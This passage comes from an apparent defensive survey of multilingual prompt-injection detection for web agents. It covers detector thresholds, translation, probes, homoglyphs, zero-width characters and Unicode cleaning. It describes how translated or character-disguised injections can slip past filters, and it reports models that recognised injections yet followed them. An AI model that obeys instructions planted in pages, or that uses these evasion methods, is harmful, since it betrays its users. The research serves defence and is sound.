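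A detector gives each page a score, and the software flags the page if the score passes a threshold. BrowseSafe-Guard, the text detector that Chen and colleagues built from a small open model, scores each page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. The highest window score becomes the page's score, so one suspicious paragraph is enough to block a long page.

A stricter threshold makes a filter raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. On pages converted to Markdown, a simplified text format, it cut BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate from 7.40% to 0.88%. Judging by the published scores, its recall (the share of attacks it catches) fell from about 94% to 84%.

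A threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms in English can work badly in another language. Suppose a detector usually scores attacked English pages around 0.8 and clean ones around 0.2, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If attacked Turkish pages score around 0.4 and clean ones around 0.1, the scores still separate the two groups, but the detector will miss most of the attacks. If all Turkish text instead scores higher than English because the detector saw little Turkish in training, there will be more false alarms. A new threshold for Turkish would fix either problem, but it wouldn't help much if the scores of attacked and clean Turkish pages overlapped.

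Researchers measure the overlap with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked page scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every attacked page above every clean one gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a detector can have the same AUROC in two languages but very different recall at the threshold its developer uses.

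Two recent studies show how thresholds behave across languages, although neither tested injection detectors. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial models that return a probability for every possible answer. The software accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9. When a model answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer met the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. One model correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. An injection detector that behaved like this would often recognise the hotel owner's line as an injection but score it too low to flag.

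Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models of the same kind in 14 languages. They set a confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were correct in English. At the same threshold in Tamil, only 90.0% were correct, because the models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy did. Accuracy at recognising a text's topic hardly changed across languages. It fell most on tasks that require judging what a text implies or whether it is toxic, including a 37-point drop in Swahili on one human-translated toxicity test. This is a bad sign for injection detectors, which have to judge what a sentence is trying to do.

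Setting a separate threshold for each language solved part of the problem. With 500 labelled examples per language, Du and colleagues restored average accuracy to 94.9%. But the models ranked their right and wrong answers less reliably outside English, so the new thresholds had to be much stricter. The models could then answer only 60% of the Tamil items at the target accuracy, compared with 85% in English. For an injection detector, the equivalent would be more missed attacks, more false alarms, or both.

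A detector that reads a page in windows could also block more clean pages in languages that need more tokens. If a language takes four times as many tokens as English, the same text fills about four times as many windows, and any of them can trigger a block. If each clean window had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the detector would block a clean page of 20 windows about 2% of the time and one of 80 windows nearly 8% of the time. These figures are calculated from an assumed error rate, and measuring false-positive rates by language would show whether the effect occurs.

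### Scores on injections from real websites

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 general-purpose or commercial models, most of which received a written detection policy and had to label each page. The test had 9,175 attacked pages and a clean copy of each. The table shows some of the results. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged pages that were attacked), and a perfect score is 100.

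| Detector | F1, HTML | False positives, HTML | F1, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 93.26 | 7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.30 | 15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 88.96 | 21.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 89.54 | 20.98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.89 | 3.77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | 26.15 | 6.45% |

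BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and costs about 18 cents per thousand pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. However, it had the advantage of being trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the other models were given only the written policy.

False positives matter more in practice than in the F1 scores, because half the test pages contained attacks and very few real pages do. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 pages and ten of them contain an injection. GPT-5.5, with a false-positive rate of 20.99%, would flag about 2,097 of the clean pages, while BrowseSafe-Guard, with a rate of 1.35%, would flag about 135. Both catch about 98% of attacks in HTML, so each would probably find all ten or miss one. About one in 215 of GPT-5.5's warnings would be genuine, compared with one in 15 of BrowseSafe-Guard's.

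A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a problem in one language. If a tenth of those 10,000 pages were in Turkish and BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 10% of them, Turkish readers would get about 100 false alarms, and all other readers combined would get about 120. The overall rate would still be only 2.2%.

We don't know whether anything like this happens, because Chen and colleagues don't report detection scores by language, even in their appendix. Their totals do allow a lower bound for the 825 injections in the test set that contain no English. BrowseSafe-Guard missed roughly 190 attacks in HTML, so even if all of those were among the 825, it caught at least 77% of them. In Markdown it missed about 570, so it may have caught as few as 31%. The true figures are probably higher, and 825 attacks are enough to measure recall for this group to within a few percentage points.

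There is some reason for concern because the detector's training data has only 41 injections in Turkish, 14 in Hindi, and none in Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. Any ability to detect injections in the last three must come from the multilingual model the detector started from and from its training on attacks in other languages.

Attackers who can keep trying don't need to change language to get past this detector. Chen and colleagues used it to protect an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let their automated attacker revise each injection. Within eight attempts, 78.91% of attacks succeeded without the detector and 60.35% with it. Within 64 attempts, the figures were 93.55% and 84.18%. When not under attack, the agent completed 97.85% of its tasks without the detector and 91.21% with it. The detector helps most against attackers who get only a few attempts, and a lucky choice of language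 would also matter most to them.

### What the original BrowseSafe found

The earlier *BrowseSafe* (2025), by Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, does include a score related to language. It sorts artificial attacks into eleven types, one of which, "multilanguage", uses text in languages other than English to get past filters that look for English keywords. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 detectors and settings on 184 of these attacks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean pages a detector lets through. Guessing would score 50%.

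Multilanguage attacks were the hardest type to detect, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 80.2% to 85.0% for the other ten types. The paper's own trained detector, an earlier and larger model than BrowseSafe-Guard, scored 82% on multilanguage attacks and 89% to 96% on the rest. It let through about 98% of clean pages overall. If it did the same in this comparison, it caught about two-thirds of the multilanguage attacks and at least 80% of every other type.

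*BrowseSafe* takes this as strong evidence that detectors rely on features of English. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the same attack in two languages, so other differences between the types could explain part of the gap. The paper's printed example also mixes French and English, so the score may reflect mixed text as much as attacks written wholly in another language. Balanced accuracy varied more with where the attack appeared on the page than with its type, averaging 91.6% for attacks hidden in HTML data attributes and about 75% for those worked into ordinary paragraphs.

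A detector's poor score can have little to do with language. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's pair of small open detectors, caught only 22% of all attacks in the test, but its balanced accuracy on multilanguage attacks, 0.66, was at least as high as on every other type. The test used long, cluttered web pages, which are probably harder for such a small model than a short prompt.

The written policy for one family of detectors listed signs of an attack, including non-English instructions meant to avoid detection. This sign is useful on English pages, but it might cause false alarms on the hotel's page, where every legitimate instruction, including how to book a room, is in Turkish. A developer could check by running the detector on clean Turkish pages.

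### Training detectors on more languages

The most obvious remedy is to train the detector on attacks and harmless text in many languages. Developers usually have few real attacks in languages other than English, so they translate English ones. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes a method that discards translations that lose the original meaning or no longer work as attacks. The method then trains a jailbreak detector to represent the same request similarly in every language, so that what the detector learns from English examples applies to other languages.

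The gap between languages varies widely in tests of existing detectors. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) introduces a small detector trained on Russian and English and compares it with four others on a set of harmful requests. The table shows each detector's recall.

| Detector | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B) | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason (0.6B) | 85.0% | 90.6% |
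| WildGuard (7B) | 90.9% | 73.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 62.3% | 69.6% |

Only WildGuard did worse in Russian. A developer who tested it alongside Qwen3Guard in English would have seen almost no difference between them. But this part of the test contained only harmful requests, so a detector could have done well by flagging too much Russian text. The new detector did worse than the other detectors on some English tests. On one, its recall was 91.0%, while all four others reached 99.0%. Training on a second language may have reduced its performance in English, although other differences in the training data could also be responsible.

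Those were requests typed by users. Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, tested detectors on indirect injections in English and Bangla. They machine-translated attack templates and documents such as emails and tables, and tested the detectors on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Their best detector combined a multilingual language model with statistics on short sequences of characters. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, with a gap of about five points between the two languages.

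F1 was a misleading measure because about 71% of the test samples were attacks. One baseline detector flagged every sample and still scored 0.83, with almost no gap between English and Bangla. False-positive rates, calculated from the published precision and recall, are more informative. The language model alone caught 98% of the attacks but also flagged about 53% of the clean samples. Adding the character statistics reduced these figures to 89% and 11%. An 11% false-positive rate would still be far too high for an agent that opens thousands of pages.

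Muhtadi and Tazwar then used the combined detector to protect seven open models. When it flagged a document, the software added a warning in English and Bangla to the model's instructions. On average, the attack success rate fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. Most of the gap between the two reductions came from Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate fell by 30 points in English and 12 in Bangla, while two of the seven models benefited more in Bangla. The weaker protection in Bangla could mean that the detector missed more attacks or that the warning had less effect on the models. Without the defense, attacks succeeded less often in Bangla than in English, which is another sign that translated injections don't automatically work better.

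In 81 controlled training runs, Du and colleagues found that skills learned in English carried over to Tamil. A few thousand examples in a weak language narrowed large gaps without closing them, and the gains diminished beyond about 2,000 examples. The choice of starting model mattered more than additional training data. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A developer planning to protect Tamil readers should therefore test the base model in Tamil before paying for Tamil training data.

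If developers test a detector only on attacks that a language model translated, it may look more reliable than it will be against attacks written by native speakers. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions in translations by people and by a language model, and the models did better on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the language model's.

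### Translating pages before screening them

Another option is to translate every page into English and run an English detector on the translation. The developer then needs only one detector and one threshold, and every improvement to the detector benefits users in all languages.

The best evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who translated each request into English before the model classified it. At the threshold of 0.9, translation nearly eliminated English's advantage, leaving a gap of 0.8 to 1.4 points. But when they set each language's threshold to allow the same 5% error rate, the model still did better on English. Translation therefore made the probabilities more similar across languages, but some languages remained harder to classify.

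*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports better results from translating prompts before a jailbreak detector reads them. The detector caught more than 96% of attacks in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with a false positive rate below 2.1% and a delay of at most 56 milliseconds. The paper also reports an F1 score of 1.00, which suggests the test was easy. All five languages are widely spoken and relatively easy to translate, and a prompt is much shorter than a typical web page.

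*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) used a language model with English instructions to screen queries in a test of privacy leaks. The model blocked every English query and 96% to 98% of those in Chinese, German and Arabic. Translating the queries back into English didn't help, though it should have if the model's only problem was reading other languages. The paper suggests that the original translation from English may have weakened the queries' intent, which translating them back wouldn't restore, but it says this test can't settle the matter. The same multilingual model did the translating, so a repeat with an independent translator would be more informative.

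For web pages, the main drawbacks of translating text for the detector are the added time and expense, because a translation model has to write out the whole page while a classifier only outputs a label. Translation is also likely to be least accurate in the languages where the detector most needs it, since translation systems learn from the same scarce text. The agent still reads the original, so an instruction that the translator garbles or leaves out could pass the detector and reach the agent intact. Giving the agent only the translation would avoid that mismatch, but any translation errors would then affect the user's task.

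### Matching attacks by meaning

A detector can also compare new text with known attacks without translating it. A multilingual embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language. The detector stores the numbers for a collection of English attacks, often called a codebook, and flags any new text whose numbers are close enough to those of a stored attack.

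*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether matching by meaning carries over to other languages, using 13,811 English attack prompts. The researchers machine-translated four sets of test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and aimed for a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. On a set of fairly uniform attacks, the detector caught 91.9% in English and between 78.5% and 87.7% in translation. On the most varied set, it caught 3.3% in English and between 4.5% and 6.4% in translation. The method carried over reasonably well when the attacks resembled those in the codebook, but failed in every language when they didn't.

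The study also shows how much using one similarity threshold for every language can distort the results. On one set of prompts, keeping false positives near 1% required a threshold of 0.79 in English but only 0.73 to 0.75 in the other languages. In another set of results, which appears to use one looser threshold throughout, the detector flagged 98.1% of attacks and 80.1% of harmless prompts in English, compared with 69.9% and 29.0% for prompts translated into Arabic by an open translation model. English prompts probably score higher partly because the codebook is also in English. Judged by recall alone, the detector would look much better in English, even though it also flagged most harmless prompts in that language.

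The detector needs no training, and a developer can add a newly discovered attack to the codebook at once. But Alanova and colleagues tested it on prompts, not web pages. The hotel owner's line is a small part of a page about rooms and breakfast, so the numbers for the whole page would mostly reflect the hotel. The detector would have to check the page in small pieces, and each piece could set off a false alarm. It would also have trouble with an ordinary request, such as signing up for a newsletter, whose meaning is suspicious only because it is addressed to an AI.

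### Reading the model's internal state

The detectors described so far analyze the text from outside the agent's model. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity while it reads to estimate whether the latest material contains an injection.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, recorded eight open models working through AgentDojo tasks. Each time a model was about to respond, they took its internal activity at a single point in the text and noted whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They used this data to train a probe that detects injections from a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity. They trained it on some kinds of attack, task and system prompt, and tested it on others. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979.

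They then made a Chinese version of AgentDojo and repeated the test with one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Language of the probe's training data | AUROC on English | AUROC on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

A probe trained without any Chinese examples still ranked an attacked case above a clean one 94% of the time. This suggests the model represents injections similarly in English and Chinese. Adding Chinese training data closed the gap with almost no loss of performance in English.

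The gap between AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.940 could matter at the low false-positive rates an agent needs. If the scores of attacked and clean cases follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.975 catches about 67% of attacks, compared with about 45% for one with an AUROC of 0.940. These figures assume a threshold chosen separately for each language. Dong and colleagues would need to report recall at a fixed threshold to show how an English probe would perform in Chinese.

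Chinese is also an easy case, because Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese text. The result is weak evidence about Amharic or Igbo. If the model can't understand an instruction, a probe may have nothing to detect, but the instruction is also less likely to work. The danger would be greater in a language where the model understands the instruction but represents it differently from English, because the probe could then miss an instruction the model can follow. Researchers could look for such cases by measuring the model's understanding and the probe's AUROC on the same instructions in several low-resource languages.

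Probes take little extra computation because the model has to process the text anyway, and in one test 256 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909. The main obstacle is that only someone who runs the model can read its internal activity, so the customers of a closed model can't add a probe themselves. Dong and colleagues found a partial solution, in which a small open model reads the same material and the probe reads that model's activity instead. On records from the other models, the Qwen3-8B probe did about as well as each model's own probe.

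### Whether resistance learned in English carries over

A developer can also train the agent's model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. According to the *BrowseSafe* paper, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results, and Anthropic trained Claude to do the same using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. If such training teaches a model to pay attention to where an instruction came from, it should work in every language the model reads well. It may do little against a Turkish attack if the model learns only the usual wording of English ones.

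Probe results give some reason for optimism. Qwen3-8B represents English and Chinese injections similarly, so training that acts on this shared signal could affect both. Dong and colleagues also found the signal in two models before their developers trained them to act as assistants. Training against injection may therefore not need to teach a model to recognise attacks from scratch in each language.

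But recognising an attack doesn't guarantee resisting it. Models had flagged 74.15% of the injections they followed. Among the models Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. A model could therefore recognise the hotel owner's line in Turkish and still follow it, if it had learned to act on that recognition only in English.

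Dong and colleagues had the software insert a short reminder at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe detected an injection. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The Chinese results cover only detection, so they don't show whether the reminder would work as well in Chinese. The method is promising for other languages because only the detection has to work in them, while the reminder can stay in a language the model reads well.

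How well a model resists also depends on how the developer words the defence. In *Hidden in Memory*'s tests with foreign-language documents, a simple warning in the system prompt stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 16.5% still succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.0% on GPT-5.4. The refined warning described earlier cut the rate to zero on all three. Differences in training may explain the different results with the simple warning, but the attack text was always in English, so these figures don't show whether resistance carries over to other languages.

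Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same open model, one to ignore English injections and the other to ignore the same number spread over several languages. They would then plant instructions in languages that neither copy had seen in this training, and count only those that the models understood. If both copies resisted equally well, developers could keep training in English and spend their money on other defences. If the multilingual copy did better, the size of the difference would show how much the extra translation and checking was worth.

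The researchers would also have to check that the models still did what their users asked in each language. A model that learned to distrust all Turkish text would resist the hotel owner's line but would be a poor assistant for someone who writes to it in Turkish. For closed models, outsiders can compare success rates across languages but can't see which languages the training covered. The *BrowseSafe* paper noted in 2025 that many injection benchmarks were private, especially those that developers use before releasing a model, so the companies may hold much of the evidence on this question.

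## Look-alike letters, invisible characters and mixed scripts

The detectors described so far had trouble with attacks translated from English into other languages. An attacker can also keep the English words but alter their characters. The text then looks the same or nearly the same on screen, but software receives different characters. Researchers often count both as one kind of disguise, although the remedies have little in common. Simple rules can undo many altered characters, but turning a Turkish sentence into English requires translation.

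Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sorted 8,663 injection templates by how attackers had built them. Their "obfuscation" class includes translation, altered characters, encoded text and plain rewording. It appeared in 5% of the templates from 13 published benchmarks, but in 69% of a sample from a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant. Attackers who face a working defence seem to disguise their text much more often than benchmark designers do, though much of that 69% could be rewording. The figure also measures what people tried, which may be very different from what works, since only about 2% of the entries in that competition and a similar one succeeded.

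This class of techniques is rarer in real incidents. Damianakis and Psounis found it in one of 13 attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026, and a documented variant of a second attack added invisible characters.

### How a person and a program read the same word

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "o" is number 111 and the Cyrillic "o" used in Russian is number 1086, although most fonts draw the two identically. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. Unicode also has zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Some of them control whether software joins the letters on either side.

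Suppose someone replaces the "o" in "hotel" with the Cyrillic letter. The table compares the result with two other changes.

| Text on the page | What a person sees | A search for "hotel" | A typical tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hotel" | hotel | Finds it | One token |
| "hotel" with a Cyrillic "o" | hotel | Misses it | Several pieces |
| "hotel" with a zero-width character inside | hotel | Misses it | Several pieces |
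| "otel", the Turkish word | A different word | Misses it | Different tokens |

The search fails because it compares code points one by one. The tokeniser has the usual spelling in its vocabulary but not the altered one, so it splits the word into smaller pieces. A language model may still recognise the word from those pieces. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tested altered questions typed directly into chatbots and found that popular models often, but not always, read a look-alike as the intended letter.

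Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. There, 130 had no visible effect, but according to the paper, some of these may show up in other browsers or editors.

### Effects on detectors

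The most detailed measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, not injection detectors, but both work on tokens. The detector in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) read only the first 512 tokens of each text. This limit cut off the end of 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of texts with look-alike letters and 99.4% of texts with zero-width characters. An injection detector with the same limit could miss an instruction near the end of a page that would fit without such characters. Reading the whole page in overlapping windows, as BrowseSafe-Guard does, avoids this problem.

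Altered characters can also make a detector flag too much. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same changes to human and machine writing and ran nine detectors on both. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of clean human texts. After they inserted zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human texts. If they had altered only the machine texts, as earlier studies usually did, that detector would have seemed to improve. Other detectors missed more of the altered machine texts, so the same change may affect detectors differently.

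An injection detector could make the same mistake by treating unusual characters themselves as a sign of attack. It would catch some disguised injections, but it would also block harmless pages that need those characters. A test of injection detectors should therefore make the same alterations to clean pages as to attacked ones.

### Effects on models that read the text

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested injections in retrieved content, the situation closest to the hotel page. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and blogs, 1,330 of which used zero-width characters. Four open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families answered questions using these pages. The system prompt included a rule to ignore any instructions in the pages, but the models followed 23.2% of the injections that relied on zero-width characters.

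Rates were much lower when the invisible instructions were placed directly in the prompt. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless the prompt drew attention to the hidden text, the models followed it at most 1.1% of the time without tools and 0% to 11% of the time with a tool for running code.

The gap between these results doesn't show that retrieved text is more dangerous than a prompt, because the two studies used different models and may have used the invisible characters in different ways. The models Guo and Wei tested were older, mostly small, and only wrote answers, so the 23.2% is weak evidence of how often a current agent would take an action.

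There is even less evidence on look-alike letters in retrieved text. Guo and Wei included some but give no separate figure for them in their main results. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) includes look-alikes, zero-width characters and transliteration in its attacks on agents but doesn't report results for each. Nobody has yet shown whether replacing some of an instruction's letters with Cyrillic look-alikes makes a current agent more likely to obey it.

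### Transliteration and code-switching

Transliteration, such as writing Hindi in Latin letters, and code-switching between languages could hide an injection from a detector trained on standard spelling. But many people write this way every day, particularly in messages and comments, so romanised Bangla in a hotel review is no reason for suspicion.

Mixing languages and writing in Latin letters cause different problems for filters. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models classified the safety of the same requests in Bangla script, in Bangla mixed with other languages, and in Bangla written in Latin letters. The requests were direct prompts, not injections. The models' F1 score, averaged across the categories, fell by 2.4 points when the text was mixed and by 7.8 points when it was romanised. The loss from mixing was similar whether the added words were English,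 Hindi or Urdu, which suggests that no single added language caused it.

Training a classifier on one form of Bangla didn't always help with another. A classifier trained on mixed text scored 85.9 on mixed text and 81.2 on Bangla script, but only 42.9 on romanised text. One trained on romanised text scored 80.2 on romanised text, 44.7 on Bangla script and 34.6 on mixed text. *BanglaShield* concludes that stable performance requires romanised examples and at least one of the other forms. Adding ordinary Bangla to a detector's training data may therefore not be enough for it to catch injections in romanised Bangla.

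A good score on romanised text can be equally misleading. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests by type, compared an English-based model with a multilingual one. The multilingual model scored 16.1 points higher on requests in native scripts. On 156 romanised or mixed requests, it scored 79.5% and the English-based model 84.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. With further training, the English-based model reached 96.2% on the romanised and mixed requests but only 73.6% on native scripts. It may have relied on Latin letters and English words, which would not help it with a page in Bangla script.

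Neither study planted instructions in a page. The small Tamil test and the *BrowseSafe* results for "multilanguage" attacks, both described earlier, come closest to testing injections with mixed text.

### What normalisation changes

Unicode often has more than one way to encode the same text. The Turkish letter "ş" can be a single code point, or an "s" followed by a separate code point for the cedilla. A search for one version would miss the other, so software converts both to a standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four such forms. NFC and NFD merge encodings only if they represent the same character and should always look the same. NFKC and NFKD also merge variants that may look different, such as wide and narrow versions of a letter, or a superscript digit and an ordinary one.

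All four Unicode normalisation forms leave a Cyrillic "o" in "hotel" unchanged. Normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, but the Latin and Cyrillic letters are separate characters that look alike. If it merged them, every Russian text would end up partly in Latin letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, therefore uses a separate table to replace look-alikes. The paper also found that normalisation helps when a detector is in use but does harm if developers apply it to the training data, because the detector then never learns from altered examples.

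Ordinary normalisation doesn't remove every zero-width character either, so developers add a step that deletes them. Guo and Wei applied NFKC and removed control characters, which cut the success rate of the zero-width attacks from 23.2% to 7.8%. Cleaning the HTML alone had almost no effect on these attacks, because the characters are part of the text itself. The rate was 4.2% with all the defences on, including a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage from the pages.

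Guo and Wei's character cleaning added about five milliseconds to a typical answer time of one second. When they cleaned the HTML as well, the share of questions the models answered fell by about two percentage points. They say their normalisation also fixes look-alike letters, but NFKC can't convert Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble.

Deleting invisible characters removes an injected instruction if the characters encode it, but if they only break up ordinary words, deleting them makes the instruction easier for the model to read. Replacing look-alike letters can likewise make an instruction easier to read. The software should therefore run the detector on the cleaned text before the agent reads the page, since cleaning alone could make some injections clearer.

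### Matching look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, sets out a procedure for finding look-alikes. It converts each piece of text into a "skeleton" in four steps:

1. Split combined characters into their parts, so that "ş" becomes "s" and a cedilla.
2. Remove characters that normally have no visible form, including zero-width ones.
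3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group.
4. Repeat the first step, in case a replacement introduced another combined character.

If the text includes a right-to-left script, the software first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The third step turns the Cyrillic "o" into a Latin one, so both versions of "hotel" have the same skeleton and a word matcher can find either.

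The skeleton is meant for comparing text. Replacing the original with it would put letters in the hotel's room prices, because the procedure turns the digit "1" into a lowercase "l". A developer's post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 entries in the list of look-alikes. It reports that the list and NFKC normalisation give different answers for 31 characters, so the result can depend on which a developer applies first.

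Shill and Nandi found drawbacks to using the whole list to clean text. Their own table of 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the substituted letters and the full list reversed 98.0%, but detection recovered only with the short table. The full list also increased false alarms on clean human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. These were detectors of AI-written text in English, so an injection detector would need its own test.

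After cleaning with the short table, normalisation and the removal of invisible characters and extra spaces, the detectors caught 86% to 104% as many of the texts with look-alike letters as they had of the clean ones. Cleaning also restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters to their exact original form. It didn't help with texts in which Shill and Nandi had replaced words with synonyms, because the characters were already normal. Translated injections also use normal characters, so cleaning won't help if an agent's filter misses Turkish ones because it was trained on too little Turkish.

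### Warnings about mixed scripts

A program can also flag words that mix scripts. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* assigns each character the set of scripts it is used in, and counts a word as mixed if its characters have no script in common. The altered "hotel" is mixed because four of its letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic. Digits and most punctuation fit any script. The standard also treats Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries as a single writing system when they are used together, so ordinary Japanese is not flagged.

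This test would miss a word written entirely in look-alike letters from another script. The standard includes a further check for such words, with a warning that the check will probably flag many legitimate ones because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike.

These rules are for identifiers such as website addresses and usernames, where a false match could send someone to the wrong site. Web pages are much more varied. A Turkish hotel might give its address in Russian for guests, so a warning about any page with two scripts would be nearly useless. Testing each word separately would cause fewer false alarms, but Russian writers join Latin abbreviations to Cyrillic words with a hyphen, and a program that splits text only at spaces would flag the result as mixed. A detector could therefore treat a mixed word as one weak sign among others.

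### Reading the page as a picture

A detector that reads a screenshot receives pixels rather than code points, so the altered "hotel" looks like "hotel" and zero-width characters disappear. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on screenshots reached an F1 score of 93.32 and wrongly flagged 6.08% of clean pages. These results are close to their text detector's results on Markdown but much worse than its results on HTML.

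Their test included only injections that also appeared in the screenshot, so it provides little evidence about invisible characters. If the detector reads a screenshot while the agent reads the page's text, an invisible instruction could reach the agent but not the detector. The defence works best when the agent also works from the screenshot. Otherwise, a text detector still has to check the text the agent will receive.

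### How cleaning can damage legitimate text

Some languages need zero-width characters for correct spelling. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives a Persian example in which the same visible letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character. In Sinhala, removing a zero-width joiner from the name "Sri Lanka" changes the first word's shape in a way readers wouldn't accept. Graves also warns that deleting all such characters would damage text in Indic scripts, as well as some emoji.

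Other cleaning steps cause different errors. The procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes accents and similar marks, which does little harm to English but would turn the Turkish word "öldü" ("died") into "oldu" ("happened"). Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would leave Russian words in a mix of Cyrillic and Latin, and Russian was the second most common page language in Chen and colleagues' collection. Even standard normalisation can change meaning. NFKC, for example, turns 5² into 52, and the Unicode Consortium says that developers must not apply NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text.

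The damage would fall mostly on people who use languages that detectors already handle badly, and a test in English would not reveal it. For example, a filter trained on little Sinhala would receive misspelled Sinhala, and an agent that also read the cleaned page could give the user a worse answer.

Developers can avoid much of the harm by cleaning a copy of the page for the detector and giving the agent the original if the copy passes. But if an instruction is written entirely in invisible characters, cleaning removes it from the copy, and the agent could still receive it in the original. To prevent this, the detector would have to read both versions, or the software would have to remove invisible characters from the agent's text except where the language needs them.

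The Unicode Consortium describes rules of the second kind for identifiers. For example, they allow a zero-width non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect, but not between two Latin letters. The checks should add little delay because these characters are rare. But the rules work better in some scripts than in others. Tamil needs a joining character in only one case, and most of the other Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without it. Someone who knows Tamil would have to write a narrower rule, and developers would need similar advice for each script they want to support.

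## Whether limits on an agent's actions make the language unimportant

Detectors and character cleaning work only if software can recognise something in the text. People who put permissions first rely instead on limits that ordinary software can enforce without interpreting the page, whatever its language.

### Four ways to limit an agent

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, as in the earlier example of an agent that can't submit forms. Confirmation lets the agent keep a permission but requires the user's approval before it acts. Data tracking labels each piece of information with its source, so the software can block an email to an address that came from a stranger's page. In the fourth approach, a model writes the whole plan before any part of the system reads untrusted text, so nothing on the page can add a step.

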